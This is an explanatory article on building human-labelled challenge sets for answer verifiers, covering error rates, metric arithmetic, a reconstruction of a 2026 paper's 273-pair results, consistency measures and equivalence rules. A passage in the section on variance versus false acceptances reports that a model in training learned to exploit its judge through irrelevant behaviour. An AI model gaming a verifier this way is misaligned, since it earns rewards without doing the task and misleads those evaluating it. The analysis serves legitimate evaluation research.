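# Building a human-labelled challenge set for answer verifiers

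## What an answer verifier does and how it can be wrong

An answer verifier is a program or model that decides whether a candidate answer to a question is correct by comparing it with a reference answer (some papers call it the gold answer) that people already accept as correct. It receives the question and both answers, and returns either accept or reject.

Developers of language models use verifiers to grade benchmarks and to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. A benchmark can contain several thousand questions, so having people read every response from each new model is impractical. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The verifier's verdict is the reward, usually 1 for accepting an answer and 0 for rejecting it.

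Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, define the task as a function E that takes a question q, a model's response r and a reference answer a, and returns 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. They split the function into two steps:

E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a)

The inner step, ε, extracts the final answer from the response, which may be pages long and contain several intermediate results. The outer step, ψ, decides whether that final answer is equivalent to the reference. A mistake in extraction can make the verdict wrong even when the comparison is perfect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a finding that the extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

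### Four answers about a bridge

Suppose a verifier compares four invented candidates with the reference answer "1,149 metres" for the question "How long is the Sydney Harbour Bridge?" "1,149 metres" is an exact match. "1.149 km" is a rephrasing, because it gives the same length in another unit. "1,194 metres" contains a subtle error, two swapped digits. "1,149 metres, opened in 1923" is a mixed-fact answer, because the length is right but the bridge opened in 1932. The equivalence rule, the written rule that defines what counts as correct, determines whether the wrong date makes the whole answer wrong, and in this example it does.

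Two very simple verifiers give different verdicts on these candidates. The first accepts a candidate only if its text is identical to the reference. The second reads the first number in the candidate, ignores the unit, and accepts the candidate if that number is within 5% of 1,149.

| Candidate | Label | Identical text | First number within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,149 metres | correct | accepts | accepts |
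| 1.149 km | correct | rejects (error) | rejects (error) |
| 1,194 metres | wrong | rejects | accepts (error) |
| 1,149 metres, opened in 1923 | wrong | rejects | accepts (error) |

The text comparison makes one mistake and the numerical comparison makes three. A builder who tested only the exact match would have seen no difference between them.

### Rules, models and combinations

Both of those toy verifiers are rule-based, meaning that a person wrote the steps and the program follows them. Real rule-based verifiers do much more. For mathematical answers, Chen and colleagues describe normalising steps that repair small syntax errors, put expressions into a common structure, simplify the algebra and reconcile physical units, before the program tests whether the two results are the same. Rules take little compute and give repeatable results, but they cover only the variations that someone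 foresaw. According to Chen and colleagues, the usual tools struggle even to match "one hundred" with "100".

Small choices in the set-up can greatly change which answers a verifier accepts. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports an audit of mathematical checkers on 31,266 pairs of expressions certified as equivalent. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, and in each disagreement one of them rejected a right answer. The four configurations in the audit accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the pairs. Whitespace and punctuation caused most of one configuration's failures on inputs it was supposed to handle.

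A second kind of verifier is a language model. It may be a general model prompted to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, or a smaller model trained for the job. Such a model can recognise that 1.149 km is 1,149 metres without anyone having written a conversion rule. It can also miss the swapped digits in 1,194, or accept text that contains no answer. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language-model judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. On Chen and colleagues' test set, the 14-billion-parameter version of CompassJudger, an open judge model, gave the right verdict 51% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter version 92%. The half-billion-parameter verifier that Chen and colleagues trained for this task reached 97%.

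The third arrangement runs a rule checker on every candidate answer, then uses a language model to recheck those the rules reject. TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that appears in several of the studies Gupta and Joshi cover, works this way. The design is meant to reduce false rejections, in which a verifier rejects a right answer. If the rules accept a wrong answer, which is a false acceptance, the model cannot correct the error because it checks only rejected answers. The model can also add false acceptances of its own, and Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's rate of these is unreported.

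In Gupta and Joshi's survey, rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while model-based verifiers tend to err by accepting wrong ones. They also cite an exception, a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones. A test that measures only one kind of error can therefore miss most of a verifier's errors.

### Counting the errors

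Every verdict falls into one cell of a two-by-two table, once people have labelled the candidates as correct or wrong. Suppose that a verifier judges 100 candidates, of which 20 are correct and 80 are wrong:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: correct | 15 (true acceptance) | 5 (false rejection) | 20 |
| Label: wrong | 4 (false acceptance) | 76 (true rejection) | 80 |
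| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these four numbers. They differ in what they divide by.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right verdicts ÷ all candidates | 91 ÷ 100 = 91% |
| Precision | true acceptances ÷ everything accepted | 15 ÷ 19 = 79% |
| Recall | true acceptances ÷ all correct candidates | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |
| False-acceptance rate | false acceptances ÷ all wrong candidates | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% |
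| False-rejection rate | false rejections ÷ all correct candidates | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 77% |

The false-rejection rate is 100% minus recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it falls sharply when either is low, and it does not count true rejections. Machine learning papers often use "false positive" for a false acceptance and "false negative" for a false rejection.

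A verifier can be 91% accurate and still reject a quarter of the correct answers. If 20 of 100 answers are correct, a verifier that rejects 5 of them and accepts 4 wrong answers has this accuracy. Its accuracy is high because most of the answers are wrong and it rejects nearly all of those. A verifier that rejected everything would still be 80% accurate. A benchmark score can hide the problem even better. The verifier accepts 19 answers, so the model under test scores 19% instead of the correct 20%, although nine verdicts are wrong. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in the total, but not when each verdict becomes the reward for a particular answer.

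Chen and colleagues reported accuracy and F1 scores that differ just as widely. On the mathematics questions in their generalisation set, which came from benchmarks they had kept out of training, one rule checker had an accuracy of 79.83% and an F1 of 11.69%. From those two figures, we can calculate that true acceptances made up only about 1.3% of the items and errors about 20%, so nearly all of the accuracy came from rejecting wrong answers. Math-Verify, another rule checker, accepted no correct answers to the classification questions in the test set, so its F1 there was zero. Its accuracy was 29.66%, all of it from true rejections, though its developers built it for mathematics, so the test was hardly fair. Two verifiers that accept almost nothing can therefore have very different accuracies, depending on the base rate, which is the share of candidates that are correct.

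When the two labels are equally common and the verifier makes as many false acceptances as false rejections, the measures agree. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) gives an example from a related task, checking solutions to scientific computing problems. Humans judged 100 of the 200 cases valid and 100 invalid, and the verifier made two false acceptances and two false rejections. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are all 98%, and both error rates are 2%.

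### What the MATH-500 counts mean

An error percentage is of little use without its denominator. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted the errors two verifiers made in judging Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The rule checker made 52 false rejections and no false acceptances, while the language-model verifier made 81 false rejections and 168 false acceptances.

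The paper gives these counts as "marginal rates", which are shares of all 500 items. The rules had 10.4% false rejections and 0% false acceptances, and the model had 16.2% and 33.6%. Calculating the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates as defined in the table above would require the number of right and wrong answers among the 500, but the counts do set lower limits on the model verifier's rates. It rejected 81 right answers, so at most 419 answers were wrong. It accepted 168 wrong answers, so its false-acceptance rate was at least 40%. By the same reasoning, at most 332 answers were right, so its false-rejection rate was at least 24%. If exactly half of the answers had been right, the model's false-acceptance rate would have been 67% and its false-rejection rate 32%. The rule checker's false-rejection rate would have been 21%, about double the published percentage.

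This mistake is easy to pass on. Gupta and Joshi define one error rate as a share of the wrong answers and the other as a share of the right answers, but then quote the MATH-500 percentages without saying that these are shares of the whole set. They also cite an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule checker had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. That figure is a share of the rejections, so it isn't directly comparable with either the per-class rates or the MATH-500 percentages.

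The examples that Cai and colleagues print show what the errors look like. In one problem the correct probability is 448/15625, and the rule checker rejected the model's answer of 0.028672, which is the same number, because it was not written as a fraction. In another the answer is −50, and the language-model verifier accepted a long string of empty answer boxes. The comparison between the two verifiers may be uneven, however. Elsewhere in the appendix, Cai and colleagues describe a language-model verifier that receives only the problem and the model's solution. If the same set-up produced the 168 false acceptances, that verifier had to judge the mathematics without a reference answer, which is harder than matching answers.

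### Ordinary samples and challenge sets

To estimate a verifier's accuracy in ordinary use, the right method is to draw a few hundred outputs at random from that use, have people label them, and fill in the two-by-two table. This method is poor at finding weaknesses, because most ordinary cases are easy. Many right answers repeat the reference word for word, and many wrong ones are very different from it. If the reference is "1,149 metres", almost any verifier will accept "1,149 metres" and reject "40 miles".

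Suppose that 5% of outputs are difficult, and that a verifier is right on 99% of the easy ones but only 60% of the difficult ones. Its accuracy on a random sample will be about 97%. A sample of 300 will contain around 15 difficult outputs, and the verifier will misjudge perhaps six of them, too few to show whether most of its errors involve units, dates or names. A verifier that was right on 90% of the difficult outputs, and equally accurate on the easy ones, would score less than two points higher.

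Published results show some of this flattening. On Chen and colleagues' generalisation set, the smallest and largest verifiers in the main comparison (0.5 and 32 billion parameters) differed by about one point in overall accuracy (95.5% and 96.6%), but by nearly four points on the mathematics questions. The set already included some deliberately varied answers, so a purely random sample might have separated the two even less.

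Researchers had earlier found the same problem in systems that answer questions about a text. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to each paragraph that was designed to distract a computer without changing the correct answer or misleading a human reader. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which here measures word overlap between an answer and the reference, fell from 75% to 36%. Standard tests had barely revealed this weakness. Verifiers also do worse on harder items. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8.

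A challenge set is a test set built from chosen kinds of difficult case rather than drawn at random from ordinary use. The one in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026), for instance, has 273 pairs of candidate and reference answers, 144 labelled correct and 129 incorrect. Because the builder decides how many cases of each kind to include, even a small set can hold enough rephrasings or swapped digits to expose a pattern of errors.

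The drawback is that the overall score no longer estimates accuracy in use. The verifier from the example above, which is right on 99% of easy cases and 60% of difficult ones, scores 97% in ordinary use but 68% on a challenge set in which 80% of the pairs are difficult. A different mix of easy and difficult pairs could have produced almost any score in between. To estimate accuracy in use from the challenge-set results, you also need to know how common each kind of case is in use, which can't be learned from the challenge set.

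## A worked case: the 273-pair set of 2026

Haozhe Wang and colleagues built the 273-pair set to test the answer verifier in their training method. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, slides and long documents. The correct answers range from a sum of money to a full sentence, so a verifier that matched text would reject many right answers. An ordinary language-model judge would be more flexible, but they expected its verdicts to vary too much between runs. They wrote their own verifier and used the set to test whether it was more accurate and more repeatable than the two alternatives.

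Errors by this verifier can distort the training through two rewards. The model earns one for a correct final answer and a smaller one, with a weight of 0.3, for describing the image well enough that a second model, which can't see the image, can answer the question from the description alone. The verifier checks both models' answers.

The set was a supporting check in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, whose main product is its training method. The abstract doesn't mention the set, and the main text gives it two paragraphs and a small table, so it would be unfair to expect the documentation of a published benchmark. But Wang and colleagues do give the exact number of pairs of each kind, which lets readers work out much more about the results than the paper reports.

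### What is in the set

The 144 correct and 129 incorrect candidates fall into four categories. The table below illustrates them with invented candidates. The reference answer, "$374,355.00", appears elsewhere in the paper, for a question about the cost limit on renewing a property management agreement for one year.

| Category | Pairs | Label | Invented candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 61 | correct | $374,355.00 |
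| Rephrasing | 83 | correct | 374,355 dollars |
| Subtle error | 79 | wrong | $374,535.00 |
| Mixed-fact answer | 50 | wrong | $374,355.00, for a two-year term |

Only the exact matches are easy by design. The other 212 pairs (78%) belong to categories that Wang and colleagues expected to be hard for at least one kind of verifier. They expected text-matching rules to fail on rephrasings and a language model with a simple prompt to fail on subtle inaccuracies. Their appendix names the four categories but doesn't define them. Every mixed-fact answer is labelled "incorrect".

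### The three verifiers

The first verifier combines an exact text comparison, a keyword search, and regular expressions, which are patterns such as "a dollar sign followed by digits". Wang and colleagues don't list the keywords or patterns, or explain how the three tests combine into one verdict.

The second is Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B, a general language model with 14 billion parameters. It receives a one-sentence prompt to judge whether the prediction is semantically equivalent to the reference answer and output TRUE or FALSE.

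The third verifier is the same language model with a much longer prompt, which sets out a step-by-step protocol. Wang and colleagues call this method Structured Verbal Verification in most of the main text and "Verbal Program", or VP, in the results, which is why they named the set the "VP-Challenge-Set". The model first decides whether the reference answer is a number, a short phrase, a multiple-choice letter or a longer passage. It then looks for a final answer inside a LaTeX box, where the model in training has to put it. A number must match exactly, although "9.5 million" and "9,500,000" count as the same. A short phrase only has to have the same meaning. If the reference is a longer passage, the model writes out in full sentences what the reference and the candidate each imply, then compares them. It finishes with a score between 0 and 1, but the paper gives no cut-off for accepting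 or rejecting an answer.

The second and third verifiers use the same language model, so any difference between them must come from the prompts or from chance. But the prompts differ in several ways. The protocol requires written working, while the plain prompt requires only TRUE or FALSE. The protocol also has a place for the question, which is missing from the plain prompt as quoted in the appendix. Suppose the question is "Which cup is fuller, the red one on the left or the blue one on the right?" and the reference answer is "left". A verifier given the question can accept "the red one", but a verifier given only the two answers can't tell that they match. If the plain prompt was run without questions, some of the protocol's advantage may come from having them. A fairer comparison would have added the question to the plain prompt and changed nothing else.

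### Recovering the counts

Wang and colleagues report three scores for each verifier:

| Verifier | Accuracy | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rules | 67.0% | 58.7% | 100.0% |
| Plain prompt | 79.1% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| Protocol | 91.9% | 92.7% | 92.3% |

We can use each verifier's accuracy and F1 to work out how often it accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. Both scores are calculated from the same two-by-two table, and we know its rows add up to 144 and 129, so we can work backwards to the table.

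Let A be the number of right answers that the verifier accepts, and E the total number of errors of both kinds. Accuracy gives E directly:

accuracy = 1 − E/273

Written in counts, F1 simplifies to:

F1 = 2A / (2A + E)

Solving for A gives:

A = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1))

For the text rules, an accuracy of 67.0% must mean 183 right verdicts, because 182 would round to 66.7% and 184 to 67.4%. So E is 90, and A = 0.587 × 90 / (2 × 0.413) = 63.96. A is the number of right answers accepted, which must be whole, so it is 64. The rules therefore rejected 144 − 64 = 80 right answers, and the other 10 errors were wrong answers that they accepted.

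The plain prompt's accuracy of 79.1% means 216 correct verdicts and 57 errors. The formula gives A = 133.4, and 133 is the only nearby whole number that produces an F1 that rounds to 82.4%. The 57 errors are therefore 11 false rejections and 46 false acceptances.

The protocol gave 251 right verdicts and made 22 errors. Here the formula gives 139.7 correctly accepted answers. Because the F1 of 92.7% is rounded, the actual count could be 139 or 140. The protocol therefore made either 5 false rejections and 17 false acceptances, or 4 and 18.

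| Verifier | Right answers accepted (of 144) | Wrong answers accepted (of 129) | False-rejection rate | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text rules | 64 | 10 | 56% | 8% |
| Plain prompt | 133 | 46 | 8% | 36% |
| Protocol | 139 or 140 | 17 or 18 | about 3% | 13–14% |

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a general version of this calculation. Its simplest method tries every possible combination of true-acceptance and true-rejection counts, and keeps those that reproduce all the published scores after rounding. The method is designed to catch mistakes in published results. If no combination fits, either a score or the description of the experiment must be wrong. The 273-pair set allows 145 × 130 = 18,850 combinations, and only those in the table above fit, so the accuracy and F1 scores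 pass the test.

The recovered counts depend on two assumptions. One is that F1 treats "correct" as the positive class. The appendix doesn't say so, but the obvious alternatives don't fit the reported figures. If F1 were calculated on the "incorrect" class, the plain prompt would need 133 true rejections, but the set contains only 129 wrong answers. If F1 were the average of the scores for the two classes, it could not exceed accuracy, but it does for both language-model verifiers.

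The other assumption is that accuracy and F1 come from a single set of verdicts. Wang and colleagues ran the language-model verifiers five times to measure consistency, but don't say whether accuracy comes from one run, a majority vote or an average. A majority vote would also give a single set of verdicts, so the calculation would not change. If the scores were averages over the five runs, the counts would be averages too, and would differ from those in the table by at most two or three.

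### What the counts add

According to the recovered counts, the text rules accepted at least three rephrasings, although Wang and colleagues write that the rules fail on all of them. The rules accepted 64 right answers, and the set has only 61 exact matches. If they had accepted only those 61, with the same accuracy, their F1 would have been 57.5% instead of 58.7%. The remark is nearly true, since the rules presumably accepted all 61 exact matches and so rejected 80 of the 83 rephrasings. Perhaps a keyword or pattern happened to match the other three.

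They also describe the rules as having high precision. The rules accepted 74 answers, of which 64 were right, so their precision was 86%, compared with about 89% for the protocol. Keyword matching may explain why a strict text comparison accepted ten wrong answers. A search for "$374,355.00" would find it in "$374,355.00, for a two-year term" and miss the error that follows.

The plain prompt is 12 points more accurate than the rules, but that gain hides a large change in the type of error. The prompt rejects 69 fewer right answers and accepts 36 more wrong ones, which fits the pattern in Gupta and Joshi's survey. Which verifier is better depends on which error matters more, and accuracy weights both equally.

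Switching from the plain prompt to the protocol removes 35 errors, 28 or 29 of which are false acceptances, so the protocol helps on this set mainly by rejecting more wrong answers. It has the best accuracy and F1, but it still accepts roughly one wrong answer in seven, a higher rate than that of the text rules.

### What consistency measures

To measure consistency, Wang and colleagues ran each language-model verifier five times on every pair and calculated the share of pairs that received the same verdict all five times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to 0.7. At a temperature of 0, the model in theory always chooses the most probable next word.

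The consistency score measures whether a verifier repeats its verdict, and it doesn't depend on the human labels. A pair counts as consistent if the verifier is right all five times or wrong all five times. The text rules score 100.0% because a fixed program always returns the same verdict for the same text, but 90 of their verdicts were wrong. A program that rejected every answer would also score 100.0%.

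Atil, Aykent and colleagues use a nearly identical measure in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024). They gave five language models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature 0 and measured the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer every time, right or wrong. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer every time on 89% but had a median accuracy of only 38%. GPT-4o did so on 50% and had a median accuracy of 69%, so choosing the more consistent model would have meant choosing the less accurate one. Answers sometimes varied even at temperature 0, possibly because of how providers speed up their models.

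Language-model judges show the same gap. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models rate 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared their scores with the average from nine people. Qwen2.5-7B gave identical scores on 92.3% of the responses, coincidentally the same as the protocol's consistency score, but its ratings correlated with the human average at only 0.34. Llama-3-8B was more consistent, at 97.3%, but its correlation was lower, at 0.28. The low correlations probably don't carry over to verifiers, because this is a small study of general quality ratings and matching an answer to a reference is an easier task. But consistency and agreement with people are independent measures for verifiers too.

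*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives one explanation for errors that repeat, which is that a judge can consistently favour a response because of its position. A judge that always chose the first of two responses, for example, would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Norman and colleagues asked judges to choose the better of two responses and showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose the first response about half the time. Qwen 3 8B's choices were highly repeatable from one run to the next, but they were 19 percentage points away from an even split.

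The consistency score also depends on the temperature the experimenter chooses. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. The plain prompt would probably have scored higher than 78.6% with the same model at a lower temperature.

Definitions of consistency vary as well. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also uses five runs, but averages the agreement over the ten possible pairs of runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses a "flip rate", the share of runs that go against the majority verdict. For a single item, the three measures give very different values:

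| Verdicts in five runs | All five identical | Agreement over ten pairs | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 to 1 | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 to 2 | 0% | 40% | 40% |

Wang and colleagues chose the strictest of these measures, in which one different verdict makes the whole item inconsistent. If every pair in the set were equally likely to receive an unusual verdict, the plain prompt's 78.6% would correspond to about 91% agreement between any two runs. But instability tends to concentrate in a few items. Yagubyan ran two judges 50 times on each of 29 closely matched comparisons, and one judge had a mean flip rate of 13.3% but a median of 4%.

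The plain prompt's score of 78.6% doesn't match any whole number of pairs out of 273, since 214 pairs give 78.4% and 215 give 78.8%. Wang and colleagues may have left out a few pairs on which the model gave no usable verdict (213 out of 271 would round to 78.6%), calculated the figure differently, or made a typing error. The protocol's 92.3% does match a whole number, 252 pairs.

### Variance or false acceptances?

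Repeatability matters in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues sample eight answers to each question and reward each one relative to the group's average. If the verifier's verdicts vary by chance, two identical answers can receive different rewards, adding noise to the training signal. They argue that the protocol's consistency is critical for stable training.

Wang and colleagues also trained two versions of the model without the reward for describing the image, one using the protocol and the other using an ordinary language-model judge. The version trained with the judge scored lower on eight of nine benchmarks, and 1.8 points lower on average across all nine. They attribute this to the judge's high variance, but they also found that the model had learned to exploit the judge, earning rewards through irrelevant behaviour.

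Exploitation by the model is at least as strong a sign of false acceptances as of inconsistent verdicts. Random changes in the verdict partly average out over thousands of samples, but a type of wrong answer that the judge reliably accepts earns a reward every time the model produces it. If the judge in the training experiment resembled the plain prompt, which accepted 36% of the wrong answers in the challenge set, the model could have found many such answers. The published results can't separate the two explanations, because the protocol is both more consistent than the plain prompt and less likely to accept wrong answers. The paper also gives only one score per benchmark for each version and doesn't indicate how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

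### What the paper leaves out

Wang and colleagues say that human experts labelled the 273 pairs, but not how many experts there were, how often they agreed or what happened when they disagreed. Wang and colleagues took the pairs from both their training data and their test data, but don't say how many came from each or how they chose them.

They documented a second check in the same paper more fully. To test the reward for image descriptions, they drew 979 cases at random, had three people judge each one, took the majority verdict and printed the whole two-by-two table, which lets readers check their conclusion. The reward rejected 90 of 640 good descriptions (14%) and accepted 44 of 339 bad ones (13%), so the two error rates are nearly equal. They conclude that the reward mostly errs by rejecting good descriptions, because these errors make up 9.2% of all cases and wrongly accepted descriptions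 only 4.5%. As with the MATH-500 counts, that difference comes almost entirely from the denominator, since the sample contains nearly twice as many good descriptions as bad ones.

The most important omission from the 273-pair set's published results is accuracy by category. The set's four categories are meant to show which kinds of answer cause trouble, but the published scores combine them, and the recovered counts separate only right answers from wrong ones. If the plain prompt's 46 false acceptances were all mixed-fact answers, it caught all 79 subtle errors, and a builder would fix the problem by clarifying the rule on partly correct answers. If they were all subtle errors, it missed 58% of the 79 and caught every mixed-fact answer, and a builder would instead make the verifier compare digits, dates and names more carefully. The protocol's 17 or 18 false acceptances can't be broken down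 by category either.

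## Writing the rule for what counts as correct

A builder has to write the equivalence rule before choosing any pairs, because a verdict is right or wrong only relative to a rule. Suppose the reference is "1,149 metres", an annotator labels "about 1,150 metres" wrong, and the verifier accepts it. This counts as a false acceptance, but the verifier may have compared the two lengths correctly and allowed for rounding.

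Some of the plain prompt's 46 false acceptances on the 273-pair set may be disagreements of this kind, because Wang and colleagues labelled every mixed-fact answer wrong but did not tell the verifier how to judge partly wrong answers.

Changing the instructions can greatly change a verifier's measured accuracy. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested general language models on the hard part of VerifyBench, a benchmark for verifiers, using both their own prompt and the benchmark's on the same items and labels. Qwen2.5-72B scored 78.5% with their prompt and under 64% with the benchmark's, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.8% and 78.6%. The prompts differ in more than their rules for what counts as correct, so we can't attribute the whole gap to those rules.

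### A definition that isn't symmetric

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, define equivalence for short answers taken from a passage of text. Given a question and its passage, a candidate can stand in for the reference if it meets two conditions:

1. It contains at least the relevant information in the reference.
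2. It adds no misleading information and no excessive superfluous information.

The definition is asymmetric, so swapping the reference and the candidate can change the verdict. The examples below come from Bulian and colleagues, and the last column applies their definition with the two answers swapped.

| Question (shortened) | Reference | Candidate | Verdict | If swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
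| What is typical of Southern California's weather, besides sunny days? | infrequent rain | rain | reject | accept |
| What acquired condition results in immunodeficiency? | HIV/AIDS | HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication | accept | reject |
| What types of teachers are retiring the most? | secondary school teachers | secondary school | accept | accept |
| How much will sea levels rise by 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | accept | accept |

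"Secondary school" is acceptable only because the question already mentions teachers. If the question had been who was retiring, the candidate answer would have left out relevant information.

Bulian and colleagues also trained a small classifier on their human judgements. It matched the human judgement on 89.7% of the test pairs, compared with 84.6% for a version that treated the two answers symmetrically. In a separate comparison, giving the classifier the question as well as the two answers raised its accuracy from 89.3% to 90.7%.

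The wording of the definition given to annotators also matters. Bulian and colleagues first asked raters whether the second answer could be used in place of the first, and kept the exact definition in the general instructions. Raters were often confused. The researchers had more success when they wrote both conditions into the question itself. They avoided the word "equivalence" because raters might have interpreted it in different ways.

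*SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines two scientific answers as equivalent if each can be transformed into the other. This symmetric definition suits formulas, because rearranging an expression loses no information. But it would reject the longer answer about immunodeficiency, because nobody could recover the part about medication from "HIV/AIDS".

The definitions leave annotators to decide what is "relevant" or "excessive", and annotators may disagree. A usable rule therefore needs more specific instructions for the cases likely to come up.

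### Numbers, units and fractions

If the reference is 3.14, is 3.146 correct? A rule can allow an absolute tolerance, which is a fixed distance d from the reference r, or a relative tolerance, which is a fixed share p of it. It accepts a candidate c if:

absolute: |c − r| ≤ d

relative: |c − r| ≤ p × |r|

An absolute tolerance of 0.01 accepts 3.146, but it also accepts 0.02 when the reference is 0.03, an error of a third. A relative tolerance scales with the reference, so it works better for measurements of very different sizes. But for large numbers, a 1% tolerance is wide enough to accept "$374,535.00" for "$374,355.00", as well as off-by-one errors in years and large counts.

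Another option is to round the candidate to the precision of the reference. With a reference of 3.14, 3.1416 matches but 3.146 doesn't, because it rounds to 3.15. Liu and colleagues' guidance takes this approach for candidates with more decimal places than the reference. Rounding avoids an arbitrary threshold, but can reject a sound calculation whose last digit differs because an earlier step was rounded.

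A builder can also leave these cases out. Liu and colleagues excluded numerical answers with ambiguous acceptability thresholds from VerifierBench, their test set of 2,817 items. This avoids disputed labels, but the set then can't be used to test how a verifier handles such answers.

Units raise a similar problem. If the question is "How long is the bridge in metres?", "1,149" is a complete answer, because the question supplies the unit. If the question is only "How long is the bridge?", the number could be in feet, which is a reason to reject it. Liu and colleagues accept answers in a different unit if they match after conversion. A stricter rule would reject "1.149 km" when the question names metres, on the grounds that following the instruction is part of the task.

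A rule based on value accepts "4/8" for "1/2" because they are equal. In one VerifierBench item, the response √8 is labelled "correct" against the reference 2√2 because the question asked only for the value. When a question asks for a simplified expression, Liu and colleagues reject an unsimplified one. Otherwise, a model could answer "Simplify 4/8" with "4/8" and be marked correct.

### Too little or too much information

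Suppose the question is "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?" and the reference is "1932". "19 March 1932" is correct and more specific, so it meets both of Bulian and colleagues' conditions. But a verifier can't confirm the day from the reference, and it can't tell from the reference that "17 March 1932" is wrong. Bulian and colleagues report that their classifier generally accepts more specific answers, and warn that a generative model may have made up the added detail. Annotators can look up every added detail, but this takes time. If they ignore the added details, they will label some false answers correct.

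If the reference is "19 March 1932" and the candidate is "1932", the verdict depends on whether the person asking wanted the day. The builder can avoid the problem by rewording the question to ask "On what date" or "In which year".

Less specific answers can also enter a set by accident. Zheng and colleagues asked language models to produce equivalent forms of correct answers, and one of their prompts gives "polar protic solvent" as an equivalent of "ethanol". Water is also a polar protic solvent, so the pair fails their test that equivalent answers can be transformed into each other. They had models and experts check the generated answers afterwards.

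A correct answer may come with extra information. "1,149 metres, opened in 1932" answers the question and adds a true fact, so rejecting it would penalise a harmless addition. "1,149 metres, opened in 1923" gives the right length but the wrong year. The rule could accept it because the question asked only about length, or reject it because it leaves the reader with a false belief. To apply a rule that rejects it, the verifier needs the opening year, which the reference doesn't include. Whether a partly right answer should earn partial credit is a further choice.

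The rule also has to define where the answer begins. Liu and colleagues tell the verifier to ignore errors in the reasoning and compare only the final answer. Under that instruction, the wrong opening date doesn't matter if it appears only in the reasoning, but it could make the candidate wrong if it appears in the final sentence.

### Doubt, corrections and missing parts

"I'm not sure, but probably 1,149 metres" gives one answer and expresses doubt about it. For multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, Liu and colleagues accept a correct final answer even if the response shows significant uncertainty. A builder could reject hedged answers on the grounds that a reader who needs a reliable figure can't use them, but the set would then test confidence as well as correctness. "1,149 or possibly 1,194 metres" is a different case because it gives two possible answers rather than one.

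When a response corrects itself, as in "1,194 metres. No, 1,149 metres", Liu and colleagues judge the last answer. A response that starts with the right answer and then abandons it is therefore wrong. If the rule accepted the right answer anywhere in a response, reinforcement learning would reward a model for listing guesses.

Whether an answer with missing parts is correct depends on what the question asks for. Suppose the reference is "23 and 29". The candidate "23" is correct if the question is "Name a prime number between 20 and 30" and incomplete if it is "Name all the prime numbers between 20 and 30". Liu and colleagues make the same distinction, but they give conflicting guidance on where the parts must appear. One of their patterns accepts a response that answers every sub-question during its reasoning, even if it doesn't collect the results at the end. Another rejects a response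 if the number of final answers differs from the number in the reference. A response that solves part (a) in its working and gives only part (b) at the end would be accepted under the first pattern and rejected under the second.

### Required formats and faulty references

An answer can have the right content but the wrong format, such as "19 March 1932" when the question asks for year-month-day. Liu and colleagues reject a formula that doesn't follow a specified output format, even if it is equivalent to the reference. The argument for strictness is that the format is part of the question, but a builder who wants to test knowledge of dates has reason not to count formatting mistakes as factual ones. Some formats exist only to help the grading program, such as the LaTeX box around a final answer, which Liu and colleagues tell the verifier to ignore.

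Finally, the reference may be wrong. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, but the reference gives 1923 and the candidate gives 1932. If annotators follow the reference, they label a true answer wrong. If they follow the facts, the verifier has to contradict the reference, which is a different task from matching answers. For a small set, the best choice is to correct the reference or remove the pair.

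### How published graders differ

Liu and colleagues print four prompts, which differ from one another on what counts as correct. The table compares these prompts with the main prompt from Zheng and colleagues.

| Prompt | Numerical answers | Candidates treated as invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, general | no tolerance stated | cut off, repetitive, irrelevant or unable to answer |
| Liu and colleagues, A and B | values match "when rounded appropriately" | cut off, repetitive or refusing |
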